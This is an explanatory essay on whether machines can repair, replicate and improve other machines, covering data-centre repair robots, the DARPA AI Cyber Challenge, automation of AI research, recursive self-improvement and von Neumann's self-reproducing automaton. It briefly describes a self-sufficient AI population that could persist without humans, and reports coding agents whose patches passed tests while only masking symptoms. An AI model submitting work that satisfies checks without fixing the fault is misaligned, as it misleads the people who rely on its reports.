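# Can machines repair, copy and improve other machines?

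## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Engineers have long built machines that work on other machines. The subject ranges from a robot arm that changes a spare part to a program that designs its own replacement. Most people encounter it in conversations about jobs, where some say that robots will need people to repair them and others answer that robots will repair the robots. Eventually someone asks whether a robot could invent a better robot, which is a different question from whether it could repair one, though the two often sound alike.

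Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has taken both sides on whether people or machines will look after robots. On Joe Rogan's podcast in December 2025, he predicted "mechanics for robots" and people who come to maintain them (Burleigh, 2025, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says people need to find success*). He also predicted a clothing industry for robots, and when Rogan asked whether robots might end up making the clothes, Huang replied, "Eventually. And then there'll be something else" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Nvidia's CEO says AI adoption will be gradual*).

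The same argument goes on over the delivery robots that already use American pavements. In the Los Angeles Times' *Delivery robots have his old job* (2026), Ali Kashani, whose company Serve Robotics operates 2,000 of them, says that the jobs of cleaning, charging and rescuing them "scale with the robots". The retort came in VICE's *When Delivery Drivers Lose Their Jobs to Robots, Some Become Robot Wranglers*: those jobs are a countdown to the day when the machines do the upkeep themselves. (Meta is reportedly testing robotic arms for maintenance in its data centres, according to Wilkins (2026), in *As If There Was Any Question About Data Centers*.)

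Forecasters care whether machines can repair, copy or improve other machines because each ability affects the total work machines can do differently. That total is roughly the number of machines multiplied by what each one can do. Repair keeps the number from falling. Copying raises the number, perhaps very fast, but only improvement increases what each machine can do.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR (an organisation that measures what AI systems can do), made these distinctions in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She proposed a "self-sufficient AI population" as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence". Such a population consists of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots behind them, that could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. To keep running, it would have to repair and eventually replace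 its own infrastructure. To grow, it could at first run more copies on the chips it had, but later it would have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips and construct buildings. To keep growing through shortages, it would have to invent new technology. Cotra expects that it would also go through an intelligence explosion, the runaway growth that the mathematician I. J. Good predicted in the mid-1960s for machines that design better machines. She leaves this out of her definition because she wants a minimal threshold.

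Cotra thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, puts the chance below 10% even within twenty years, and his median is fifty. These are personal judgements, and a good part of the gap between them comes from different views about upkeep. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out, which makes it uneconomical however clever it is. Cotra suspects that weak brains limit today's humanoid robots more than weak bodies do.

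### Five achievements

Take a warehouse robot that lifts boxes, and suppose that its elbow joint has worn loose. Machines might do five different things about it.

1. *Repair*, or maintenance: another machine takes out the worn joint and fits a new one of the same type, so that the arm works as its design requires.
2. *Replication*: machines build a second robot to the same drawings, and in time its elbow wears loose as well.
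3. *Improvement within limits*: engineers let a program vary the joint's thickness, lubricant and top speed within ranges that they have chosen, and the program finds the combination that lasts longest.
4. *Invention*: a machine comes up with an arm that nobody had put among the options, for instance one that bends along its whole length and has no elbow to wear out.
5. *Recursive self-improvement* (RSI, a term with several competing definitions): the system that designed the new arm designs a replacement for itself, which is better at designing arms and also better at designing the next replacement.

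The list runs from modest to ambitious, but machines needn't master the tasks in that order. A program can find a longer-lasting elbow without being able to pick up a screwdriver, and a machine that fits elbows may have no part in choosing them. Success at one task is therefore weak evidence about the others, and it helps to ask which one a bold claim concerns. In February 2026, according to The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft 'Von Neumann probe'* (2026), Elon Musk claimed that Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus would become the first von Neumann machine. The term is named after John von Neumann, who first studied the logic of machines that reproduce themselves. Taken literally, the claim is only about replication, since Optimus robots could build copies of themselves for a century without the copies getting any better.

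People most easily confuse invention with recursive self-improvement (RSI). An arm without an elbow makes a warehouse robot better at lifting boxes, but that doesn't bring the next design any closer, except perhaps by saving money that somebody then spends on research. For each improvement to lead to the next, the designer has to get better. That is why the argument moves so quickly from robots to AI models, where the designer and the thing it designs can be of the same kind.

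### Designs, models and training

A design is a description that somebody can use to build a machine or program and to recognise faults in it. The warehouse robot's design consists of drawings, a parts list and tolerances. If the drawings allow the elbow a tenth of a millimetre of play and a gauge shows half a millimetre, the elbow is faulty. Somebody without the drawings couldn't tell that from the measurement alone.

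The Los Angeles Times found a Serve delivery robot waiting at a crossing where the light turns green only after a pedestrian presses a button. Its screen displayed a request for a passer-by to press the button. The robot wasn't broken. Serve's engineers had designed it without arms, so a mechanic who restored it perfectly to that design would leave it stuck at the same kerb. Whether work counts as repair depends on the design, and people who "look after" robots today spend much of their time making up for what the design lacks.

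Software has a design too. In an ordinary program, a programmer writes every rule by hand. If the warehouse robot must tell cardboard boxes from plastic crates, she might write tests for colour, shine and the sharpness of edges. When the robot mistakes one for the other, she looks for the rule at fault and rewrites it.

An *AI model* is also a program, but people write only a small part of it. The rest is a long list of numbers, many billions of them in a large language model (the kind that produces text). A fixed sequence of calculations uses these numbers to turn an input into an output. *Training* is the process that sets the numbers. To train a model for the box problem, the programmer collects many thousands of photographs, each labelled with the right answer. The numbers start out more or less random. The training program runs a photograph through the model, compares the output with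 the right answer, calculates whether raising or lowering each number would reduce the error, and changes them all slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many times with more photographs. Language models start with a similar procedure, in which the right answer is the next piece of some existing text. Later rounds of training favour responses that people or automatic checks have rated well.

Nobody has written down what any particular number in the model should be, so if the finished model mistakes a wet box for a crate, there is usually no single faulty line to correct. The closest thing a model has to drawings is the training code, data and settings that produced it. Anyone with the file of numbers can copy the model in minutes at almost no cost, but each copy still needs a chip to run on, and someone has to build that chip.

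An *agent* is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task in many steps, using the result of each step as input for the next. An agent can correct a piece of code, run it, find that it still fails and try something else, whereas a model that just answers questions can only suggest a correction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, points out in *Import AI 455* (2026) that in products such as Anthropic's Claude Code, one agent may also supervise several others, each working on its own part of a project.

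All of this uses *compute*, the amount of calculation available for training, testing or running models. It depends on how many chips a company has, how fast they are and how long it can use them. A company can get a better model by using more compute or by finding a method that needs less. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures the second route and is defined as the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If the old method needed *C*₁ and the new one needs *C*₂, efficiency has risen by a factor of *C*₁/*C*₂. A drop from 100 units to 25 is a fourfold gain, so a company with 1,000 units can now train roughly the model that would once have needed 4,000.

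According to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about the automation of AI research, companies have begun to track this. They measure how much compute it takes to reach a fixed training loss, which is the model's average error on its training examples. This gives a clear number, but a lower error doesn't translate neatly into more useful work. The distinction between adding chips and improving methods will matter a good deal later, because more chips require factories, whereas a better method may need only experiments on the chips already in place.

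To compare models, researchers use *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. SWE-Bench, for example, consists of real problems that programmers had reported in shared software projects, and the model has to fix them. Clark reports that the best score was about 2% when the benchmark appeared in late 2023 and 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. At that height a benchmark *saturates*: it no longer tells strong models apart, and some of the remaining errors may lie in the test. (Clark notes that about 6% of the labels in one set of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, are wrong or ambiguous.)

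A less obvious weakness is that test-makers prefer clean tasks, which are easy to score. Toner and colleagues say that benchmarks therefore contain far too few "messy" tasks, where the instructions are vague, the worker needs a lot of background, other people are involved, or success is hard to define. A score of 94% is good evidence of performance on tasks like those in the set, but much weaker evidence of performance over a week in an actual research group.

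### Repairing a model and training its successor

"AI that fixes itself" could mean two quite different things. One is repairing a training run that has failed. A large run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and in that time chips fail, connections drop, and bugs in the code make the error rise when it should fall. Engineers save the model's numbers at intervals so that, when the run fails, they can replace the chip or correct the code, load the last good save and carry on. Toner and colleagues count keeping experiments from crashing and finding and fixing bugs among the routine tasks of a research engineer. The company ends up with the model it had planned to train, so this is like replacing the worn elbow with a new part of the same type.

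A *successor* is a model that does the job better than its predecessor because somebody changed the design or training, for example by using different data, arranging the calculations differently, or finding a better way to score answers during training. An agent that rescued every failed training run for ten years would deliver every planned model on time, but someone else would still have to plan a better one.

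News reports tend to blend repair and improvement. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) cites new coding models that "can debug themselves and optimize their architectures" as a sign that recursive self-improvement may have begun. Debugging is repair because it makes a program work as its programmers intended, whereas changing an architecture (the layout of a model's calculations) alters the intended design.

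The line between repair and improvement isn't always sharp. Suppose engineers discover that a bug scrambled a third of their current model's training data, so they fix it and train again from scratch. Every number in the new model is different and its scores go up, but this is still repair, because the engineers have only carried out the original recipe properly. Improvement can also look like repair. According to Clark, most AI progress happens when researchers take a system that works, scale up some part of it, see what breaks, engineer a fix, and scale it up again. The larger system has never worked before, so there is no earlier state to restore, and each fix is part of making a successor. An agent can use the same debugging skill in both cases, so to tell which one it is doing, we have to know whether the design came before the fault or is still being worked out.

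### The stages of AI research and development

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produce more capable AI models. It has six main stages: choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it, judging the result, and training the final model.

The robot's trouble with wet boxes illustrates these steps. Someone first has to suspect that the cause could be a lack of dark, shiny cardboard in the training photographs, and decide that the idea is worth a month's work. The researchers might then plan to train two small models, identical except that one is also trained on artificially darkened pictures, and compare them on photographs that neither was trained on. Someone writes the code that darkens the pictures and starts both runs. Someone also watches the runs and restarts them if they crash. If the second model makes fewer mistakes, the researchers must judge whether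 the difference is more than luck and whether it is likely to hold in a model a thousand times larger. If they believe it is real and will hold, they add the change to the recipe for the full-sized model, together with dozens of others, and the company commits its compute to the long and expensive final run.

Different people tend to do these things. Toner and colleagues divide the work between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve compute. Engineers write the code, look after the runs and look for bugs and savings. Engineers also tend to do the routine analysis of results, so both jobs involve judgement. There is also work outside the experiments, such as raising money, hiring, and buying and managing the hardware.

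Many benchmarks test coding and debugging, and a few test running experiments, but in January 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of none for coming up with ideas or setting the direction of research. Benchmark scores therefore mostly measure the middle stages of research. How much that matters depends on where progress comes from. Clark thinks it comes mostly from engineering, with an occasional idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which used resources far more efficiently. In May 2026 he judged that AI could not yet produce radical new ideas of that sort. He also thought it might not need to, because systems that did only the engineering could still improve themselves, though more slowly.

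## Restoring a machine to its existing design

Repair is the easiest of the five achievements to judge because whoever does it knows the goal in advance, which is to make the machine work as designed again.

Even a repair that only restores the existing design takes five steps. Suppose the warehouse robot with the worn elbow has begun to drop boxes. A person or machine has to notice the problem (detection) and then work out that the elbow is causing it, not the camera or the gripper (diagnosis). The repairer then has to reach the joint, which may mean unscrewing a cover and holding a bundle of cables out of the way. Next, the repairer replaces or adjusts the part, and finally checks the repair, for example by measuring the play in the new joint and having the robot lift a few test boxes. If machines do four of these steps and a technician does the fifth, the technician has less to do, but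 the robot still stands idle until the technician arrives.

### What robots do in workplaces

Machines have advanced furthest in detecting faults. Novva Data Centers, a company in Utah, sends a team of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots around a 1.5-million-square-foot site. Their thermal cameras can detect an overheating power unit before it fails, according to Jacobs in *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities*. The robots then alert the staff, who handle the rest of the repair.

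Diego Galar, a professor who writes on maintenance, thinks this is typical. In Maintworld's *The Last Technician* he argues that industry has largely solved sensing, but that robots still rarely turn a valve or replace a module. He attributes this more to the equipment than to the robots. A technician who finds a stiff valve or a missing label can improvise, but a robot needs a threshold for "worn", a part it can identify, and an accurate model of the plant. Galar points out that the maintainability standard published in 2025 never mentions who does the maintenance, leaving a tacit assumption that a person does it.

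Friedrich, Csiszar and colleagues (2025) describe the same gap in *Efficient task and path planning for maintenance automation using a robot system*. They write that engineers had studied automatic fault diagnosis at length but had no general method for getting a robot to restore a machine to its intended state. They wrote the manuscript in 2017, so the gap is old. I'm less sure Galar is right that robots don't lack dexterity.

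*Maintenance automation* (2025) reports experiments in which a robot arm had to replace a valve and a lubricant without help, including taking the equipment apart and reassembling it. Some errors were physical: a gripped component slipped, a screw came off the tool, or a noisy force sensor failed to detect that a part had made contact.

Data centres are a good place to try robot repair because they contain thousands of identical parts in known positions, and some are short of technicians. Meta is testing robots from Watney Robotics, Kinova and ABB. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), citing WIRED, lists their tasks as swapping network cables, restarting servers, cutting power to equipment and reseating hardware (pulling a component out and pushing it back in). One device is little more than a mechanical finger that presses the power button on a small computer, according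 to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*. The figure in TechRadar's headline, that robots could take over 80% of human work, comes from one worker's fears rather than a measurement. Techstrong IT reports that the robots still need human supervision and can be slower than technicians.

Microsoft has a robot that handles transceivers, the small plug-in units that connect servers to optical cables, and its vision system helps it avoid disturbing nearby cables. Google has shown video of robots at one of its sites and tested them for managing hard drives, as Data Center Dynamics' *Google tests robots for managing data center hard drives and equipment* reports.

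SoftBank has instead changed the equipment, as Galar recommends. In September 2025 it announced a server rack without cables, so that a robot can pull out a faulty unit and insert another (Robotics and Automation News, *SoftBank develops ‘robot-friendly’ server rack to enable automation at data centers*). *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes a much more elaborate version for data centres in orbit, in which a machine like a tool changer would swap cartridges of computing hardware. The machine would put the old cartridge in quarantine, fit the new one while controlling force and alignment, and test the electrical isolation, optical surfaces and cooling contact before returning the bay to service. This is only a plan, but it is unusually explicit about the final check. The paper also favours a specialised machine over a humanoid for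 the most common swaps, on the grounds that a machine with fewer ways to move is more repeatable and easier to verify.

The Walker S2, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company UBTech, already does one complete, though very easy, maintenance job on itself, which is changing its battery. It carries two battery packs. When one runs low, after about two hours of walking or four of standing, the robot goes to a charging pod, leaves that pack to charge and fits a full one, while the second pack keeps it running (Edwards (2025), in *UBTech unveils ‘world’s first’ humanoid robot to autonomously swap its own battery*). UBTech says the swap takes less than three minutes. Recharging takes up to 90 minutes, according to heise online's *Working 24/7*. Leaving out the walk to the pod, a robot that walked for two hours and then recharged for 90 minutes would work 57% of the time, while one that swapped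 packs in three minutes would work nearly 98%.

UBTech designed every step of the battery swap to be easy. A charge reading replaces diagnosis, the robot's hands can reach the pack, and a fresh one is in a known slot. Repairing a worn elbow would have none of these advantages. Commercial use is also at an early stage. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes UBTech's partnerships with technology giants so far as pilots and concept tests.

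Humanoids depend on people for most other servicing, and there may not be enough trained technicians. Pittelkow (2026), in *Don't Just Build Robots, Build Trust*, warns that manufacturers are rushing into pilots without the technicians and spare parts to keep the machines running. He writes that support for mobile robots and for robot arms that work beside people has cost up to three times the purchase price over a system's life. He also cites a finding by Roboworx that preventive maintenance and trained technicians have cut breakdowns by as much as 90%, though Roboworx sells robot maintenance and so has an interest in that figure. His example of diagnosis is a warehouse robot that was found with a handwritten "On Strike" sign on it and turned out to be misconfigured, with no broken parts.

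### Robots that repair robots

Around 2000 Curt Bererton, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, set out to show that robots could repair one another. He built two small robots out of removable electrical modules and used a mechanism like a forklift to lift a module out of one robot and put in a replacement. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) report that the robots worked well and could detect and diagnose faults as well as repair them.

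*Toward a Team of Robots with Repair Capabilities* (Bererton and Khosla, 2000) describes a camera-based docking system that let one robot line up with another and replace its modules autonomously. It reports the starting positions from which docking succeeded and the average time docking took. But *Towards a team of robots with reconfiguration and repair capabilities* (Bererton and Khosla, 2001) says that a person operated the final system remotely and that the exchange took place on a test bed. The robots showed that very simple machines could physically exchange modules, which many people had doubted, but they are weak evidence that robots could carry out the whole repair without a human operator.

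Bererton thought commercial robots would begin by diagnosing their own faults for a human technician, much as a photocopier shows where the paper is stuck. One of the next steps would be for robots to tow broken ones to a repair shop. Two decades later, Novva's patrols still fit the first stage fairly well. Full mutual repair matters most where people can't go. *Concepts of Self-maintaining Robots and Their Design* (2021) gives the example of nuclear disposal sites, where robots become contaminated and nobody wants to take them out for servicing, and proposes teams of robots that diagnose and replace one another's modules.

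Working on itself is harder for a robot because the tool and the fault are on the same body. In 2019 Takayuki Murooka, Kei Okada and Masayuki Inaba of the University of Tokyo studied this problem with the PR2, a two-armed research robot. They gave it computer-aided design (CAD) drawings of its own body, which included the position of every screw. A program used these and the robot's joint angles to calculate where a screw was and how to bring a screwdriver to it. Often the arm would hit the body or a joint would reach its limit, so the program also searched for a sequence of movements in which the robot changed its grip on the screwdriver. If a screw was in a convenient place, the PR2 could turn the screwdriver just by rotating its wrist.

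The PR2 did tighten its own screws, but it couldn't detect directly which one was loose. Robotics and Innovation's *Researchers teach robot how to repair itself* explains that it could notice only a mismatch between its actual pose and its digital model, which suggested that something was wrong somewhere. That is detection without much diagnosis. Roberts (2023), in *Our future could be full of undying, self-repairing robots*, adds that the technique would work only for non-critical components. A PR2 with a dead motor in its shoulder can't hold a screwdriver up to the shoulder, and needs a second robot, as in Bererton's design. (Roberts also mentions a Belgian robot with soft, self-healing legs. Its makers stabbed one leg six times, and after a few minutes the robot walked off. No tool or spare part was necessary, but this helps only with damage to the material itself.)

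Columbia University's Truss Links avoid much of the difficulty by making the parts interchangeable. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes each link as a motorised bar that weighs 280 grams and can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. Magnets at the ends let the bars join at almost any angle. Six bars can form a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base, which moves by toppling and crawling. Adding a seventh as a walking stick turns it into what the researchers call a ratchet tetrahedron.

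In one of two kinds of repair experiment, structures made of three or six links crawled off a 30-centimetre ledge, so that the impact broke some of the magnetic connections but not the links themselves. A triangle, a three-pointed star and a larger shape all re-formed and crawled away, but several other attempts failed, some because links had rolled out of reach.

In the other experiment, a ratchet tetrahedron replaced a "dead" link that served as its walking stick. Each link is programmed to contract and let go when its battery runs too low. The tetrahedron first latched on to a spare link, then dropped the dead one, which rolled away down the slope. It toppled twice to get into position, picked up the spare after about three minutes, and was walking with it again after a little over six. Replacing a whole link removes most of the need for diagnosis, because nobody has to know which component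 inside it failed.

An operator at a keyboard controlled the links in every physical experiment, sometimes by starting a pre-programmed movement. The pickup also required the slope. The Truss Links are therefore good evidence that machines can be designed so that others of their kind can repair them, but they provide almost no evidence that the machines can do the repair on their own. The researchers plan to add sensors and learned controllers, but each link already costs more than $200 in materials.

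### Programs that repair programs

Software is much easier to repair than hardware. Reaching the faulty part only requires opening a file, not unscrewing anything. One correct fix can also work for every copy of the program, while a worn elbow joint has to be replaced on each robot separately.

The largest test so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. In the August 2025 final, systems built by seven teams worked on real open-source software for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. The organisers had planted 63 security flaws, most made by hand and modelled on historical ones. To prove a flaw existed, a system had to find an input that triggered abnormal behaviour such as a crash. It then traced the cause, wrote a patch, rebuilt the program and tried the same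 input again. Most systems also ran the project's own tests.

Together, the systems in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They therefore patched 68% of all the flaws, or 80% of those they found. In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% of the flaws and patched 25%. Teams in the final took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. DARPA also gives an average cost of about $152 per task, which covers more than repairs. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a successful task could be a patch, a proof that a flaw existed, an assessment of a bug report, or a bundle that linked such findings.

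A patch can stop a crash and still be wrong. In *SoK*, a detailed analysis of the final, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) tried two simpler coding agents on the same flaws and had experts read every patch that passed the automatic checks. The experts rejected 38% of the patches from one agent (Anthropic's Claude Code) and 46% from the other. The error rate was 16–21% for the more accurate systems in the competition. Some patches treated only the symptom, for instance by capping how many times a loop could run when the real fault was that it never ended. Another patch prevented a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

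These failures show why the last step of a repair is hard to automate. Tests cover only part of what a program should do, so a machine that keeps changing the program until the tests pass may restore that part and damage the rest. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the competition's organisers checked patches by hand afterwards. The language model in the comparison dated from early 2025, and newer ones may well make fewer such mistakes, but someone still has to supply a better standard of correctness than the tests.

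Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to how stable the repair systems were, and three of the seven had severe stability problems. Two of them probably had trouble with Wireshark, a network-analysis program that took up about a terabyte of disk space once built for testing. Another ran out of memory on the machine that assigned its work and never recovered. The rules allowed no human help, so a fault in a repair system could stop all its further repairs.

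The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these in August 2025, with 11 patches, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, 12 of them patched. DARPA and its partner agency have since offered $1.4 million in prizes for using the technology in critical infrastructure, and the teams agreed to release their systems as open source. *PatchIsland* continues the research with a system that coordinates several AI agents for continuous repair. But volunteers who maintain small projects may not benefit soon, because the competition systems ran on rented clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge.

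### How long repair can keep a fleet going

In *An analysis of cooperative repair capabilities in a team of robots*, Bererton and Khosla (2002) built a reliability model to compare teams with and without repair, because they thought intuition was a poor basis for spending millions of dollars. A much simpler calculation gives the main result on how much it matters if robots can fix most faults but not all of them.

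Suppose that a robot fails on average once every 500 working hours, and that other robots can fix 90% of faults. Each failure then has a 10% chance of being the last. On average the robot meets 1/0.1 = 10 failures, including the one that ends it, so its expected working life is 10 × 500 = 5,000 hours, or about seven months of work around the clock. In general, if *T* is the average time between failures and *c* is the share of faults that robots can fix, then

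expected working life = *T* / (1 − *c*).

With *c* at 99%, the robot has 100 failures on average and lasts 50,000 hours, nearly six years. Raising *c* from 90% to 99% removes nine out of every ten fatal faults, so the robot lasts ten times as long, whereas doubling the time between failures would only double its life. The last few per cent are likely to be awkward faults, such as a cracked frame or an intermittent short circuit, for which nobody has prepared a cartridge. Timothy Lee's imaginary robot, whose elbow motor wears out in a week, would last ten weeks on average with *c* at 90%.

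Individual robots' lifetimes vary widely around the average. If 90% of repairs succeed, one robot in ten is lost at its first failure, and slightly more than half are gone by the seventh. The formula also assumes that a repaired robot is as good as before, that the chance of a successful repair doesn't fall with age, and that a repairer and the right spare part are always available. Supplying the parts is a large problem that belongs with the building of new machines. The repairers' time is easier to estimate. A fleet of 1,000 such robots has two failures an hour, so if each repair takes another robot five hours, ten robots must work full time on repairs.

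Repair can't make the same fleet grow. If 90% of breakdowns are repaired, the fleet at first loses about one robot every five hours. At 99% it loses about one every fifty hours, and at 100% it loses none but still has only 1,000 robots. Repair can return a broken robot to service, and a skilled repairer might make one working robot from two wrecks, but the number in service can never exceed the number built.

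### Cases on the border of repair

Some of the work in the experiments above resembles repair but changes the machine's design. The PR2 that tightened its own screws also fastened hooks to its body so that it could carry more bags. *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2022), a survey, classes both as "self-augmentation", which makes sense if the question is what a robot can do with its own body. But tightening the screws restored the PR2 to its existing design, while adding hooks improved on that design. The robot used the same skill for both tasks, and there is no evidence that it came up with the idea of adding hooks.

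When a Truss Link robot picks up another link, it can be repairing or improving itself. The ratchet tetrahedron was repaired when it replaced its dead walking stick, because it returned to a shape it had already had. When a plain tetrahedron picked up its first walking stick, it became a different robot, and its speed down a 10-degree slope rose by over 66.5%. It was faster because each crawling cycle took 16 seconds instead of 36, even though it covered less ground per cycle (about 0.20 body lengths instead of 0.27). This wasn't a repair, because nothing was wrong with the tetrahedron. The robot didn't invent the change either, since the researchers had worked out the sequence of shapes and an operator carried it out.

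*Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), by Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Jean-Baptiste Mouret, describes a harder case, a six-legged robot that finds a new way to walk after it is damaged. Before the damage, a program used a simulation to build a map of thousands of ways to walk, with an estimate of how well each would work. The researchers then damaged the robot, for example by removing a leg. The robot tried a promising gait from the map, measured how fast it moved, and raised or lowered its estimates for similar gaits. It repeated this until it found a gait that worked well enough, which took less than two minutes and didn't require diagnosing which leg was at fault.

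The robot's recovery is more accurately called compensation than repair. It could walk again, which restored some of the function its design specified, but the leg was still missing, so the robot no longer matched that design. The difference matters in practice because compensation uses up the machine's reserves. A six-legged robot can limp on five legs, and perhaps on four, but if it keeps losing legs it will eventually be unable to walk, whereas a new leg would return it to its original condition.

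The most common case is also the hardest to classify, because the repair improves the machine. Suppose the warehouse robot's elbow wears out and the mechanic has none of the original type left, so it fits one with a harder bearing that lasts twice as long. This counts as repair because the arm lifts boxes as its design requires, but the longer life is also an improvement. The harder bearing becomes part of a new design only if someone changes the drawings. Otherwise, the next robot to come off the production line will have the old elbow.

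## Building more machines of the same design

Repair can't make a fleet grow, so somebody or something has to build new robots. Many people have thought it obvious that machines couldn't keep doing this by themselves. They argue that no number of cars could build the assembly line that makes them.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, collects several arguments for doubting that a machine can copy itself. One is that a machine can only make something simpler than itself, so each generation would lose something and the line would eventually fail. Another is that a machine would need a description of itself to make a copy, and if that description were part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end.

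John von Neumann says in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which includes his lectures of December 1949, that he could convince himself either that a machine can build another as complicated as itself or that it can't. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts people make with it. And a machine that builds another must hold a complete plan of it and rules for carrying out the plan, which seems to make the builder more complicated. But living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over many generations simple organisms have had far more complicated descendants. Nobody understood organisms well enough to settle the question by studying them, so von Neumann designed a machine on paper.

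### How von Neumann's machine copies itself

Von Neumann imagined his self-reproducing machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts of about a dozen kinds: girders, "muscles" that contract, devices that weld or cut, and a few that process signals. If the parts are too elaborate, there is nothing left to explain. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that lacks only the fuse. If the parts are single atoms, the details of physics and chemistry obscure the problem. Von Neumann left the question of fuel and energy for later.

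The machine works from a description, which he pictured as a long chain of girders. At each link, a side piece stands for 1 and a missing side piece for 0, as on a punched tape. Call the object to be built X, and the chain that describes it φ(X). The machine has three units:

- The *constructor*, A, follows the instructions in φ(X) and builds X out of loose parts. It uses up the chain in the process.
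- The *copier*, B, turns one chain into two identical ones, link by link. It doesn't carry out any of the instructions.
- The *controller*, C, starts the other two at the right moments.

To make an X, C first starts B, which copies the chain φ(X). C then starts A, which uses one of the two chains to build X. Finally, C attaches the remaining chain to X and releases them together, so the new X carries its own description.

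So far X could be a bicycle. Von Neumann's decisive step was to give the machine the chain that describes A + B + C, which is the machine itself. The same steps now produce a second A + B + C with φ(A + B + C) attached, so the offspring can do everything the parent did. (There is a small catch, which the book's editor, Arthur Burks, points out. B makes two chains, A uses one and the offspring takes the other, so the parent has none left and can't reproduce again. If B makes three, both machines end up with one.)

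There is no endless regress because the chain describes only A, B and C, not itself. The copier makes the offspring's chain, and it needs no description of what it copies. Freitas and Merkle think this double use of the chain, which one unit interprets and another only duplicates, resolves the paradox. Similarly, a cook can follow a recipe to bake a cake and photocopy the recipe for a friend, so it doesn't need to include instructions for writing itself. Von Neumann also denied that his argument was circular, because he had defined all three units for any X before he chose A + B + C as X.

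A machine might instead copy itself by inspecting its own body. Von Neumann thought this harder than copying from a linear description, because a machine's parts connect in all directions and the copier can easily lose track of which ones it has dealt with, whereas it can follow a chain from one end to the other. Living cells also use a linear description, DNA, which they both read and copy. Freitas and Zachary (1981) remark that the logic of von Neumann's machine is very close to the way organisms reproduce.

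Loose parts in a tank are hard to analyse mathematically, so von Neumann later switched to a grid of cells. Each cell can be in any of 29 states and changes according to the states of its neighbours. Freitas and Gilbreath report that he formally proved self-reproduction was possible in this version, although he died before finishing the manuscript.

### Errors that later generations inherit

A machine that builds exact copies of itself disproves the claim that each generation must be simpler than the last. Von Neumann then added a fourth unit, D, which can be any device and plays no part in reproduction. Suppose D is an arm for lifting boxes, and an accident changes one element somewhere in the system.

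If the accident damages A, B or C, the machine will usually fail to reproduce properly. If it damages the arm, the offspring's arm will still be sound, because A builds it by following the chain, not by copying the parent's arm. If it changes a link in the part of the chain that describes A, B or C, the offspring will be sterile. If it changes a link in the description of the arm, the offspring and every later generation will have the altered arm, because B copies the changed chain exactly.

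This kind of error allows complexity to grow, because the constructor can follow a long chain as well as a short one. If an error repeats the stretch that describes a joint, the offspring has an extra joint and is more complicated than its parent. A later error can then alter only one of the two joints. Von Neumann concluded that there must be a critical size below which machines can build only simpler machines, and above which they can build machines at least as complicated as themselves. He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts, if the parts were as simple as his, but said that he had no good estimate. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explain that he considered copying alone trivial, since crystals do it, and was looking for the conditions under which machines could evolve.

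Von Neumann didn't show that useful improvements will occur. He expected most random changes to be fatal, and a machine with an extra joint in its arm may drop more boxes. Nothing inside the machine compares arms and keeps the better ones, so the selection would have to come from an engineer or from surroundings in which worse machines leave fewer offspring. Von Neumann asked whether machines that build machines could progress from less efficient types to more efficient ones, but thought someone would first have to define efficiency more clearly. His proof removes an objection to the idea that successive generations of machines could improve, but it doesn't estimate how often or how quickly they would.

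### How much help the machines need

Von Neumann's machine is supplied with its parts, whereas a real robot factory depends on miners, chip makers and lorry drivers. The English novelist Samuel Butler thought machines could have a reproductive system despite such dependence. He compared machines with living things in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863. His 1872 novel *Erewhon* contains the argument that machines already produce nearly all other machines, which amounts to a reproductive system even though people have to help. Red clover has a reproductive system too, though it needs the bumblebee to reproduce. But Butler granted that machines so far had no more than "the germ of a true reproductive system".

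Samuel Butler reasonably argued that machines can be said to reproduce even though they need people's help, just as clover needs bees. But clover would die out without its bees. To find out whether machines could multiply without people, we have to measure how much help they need. Engineers do this with *closure*, the share of parts, materials, energy and instructions that a group of machines can supply for itself.

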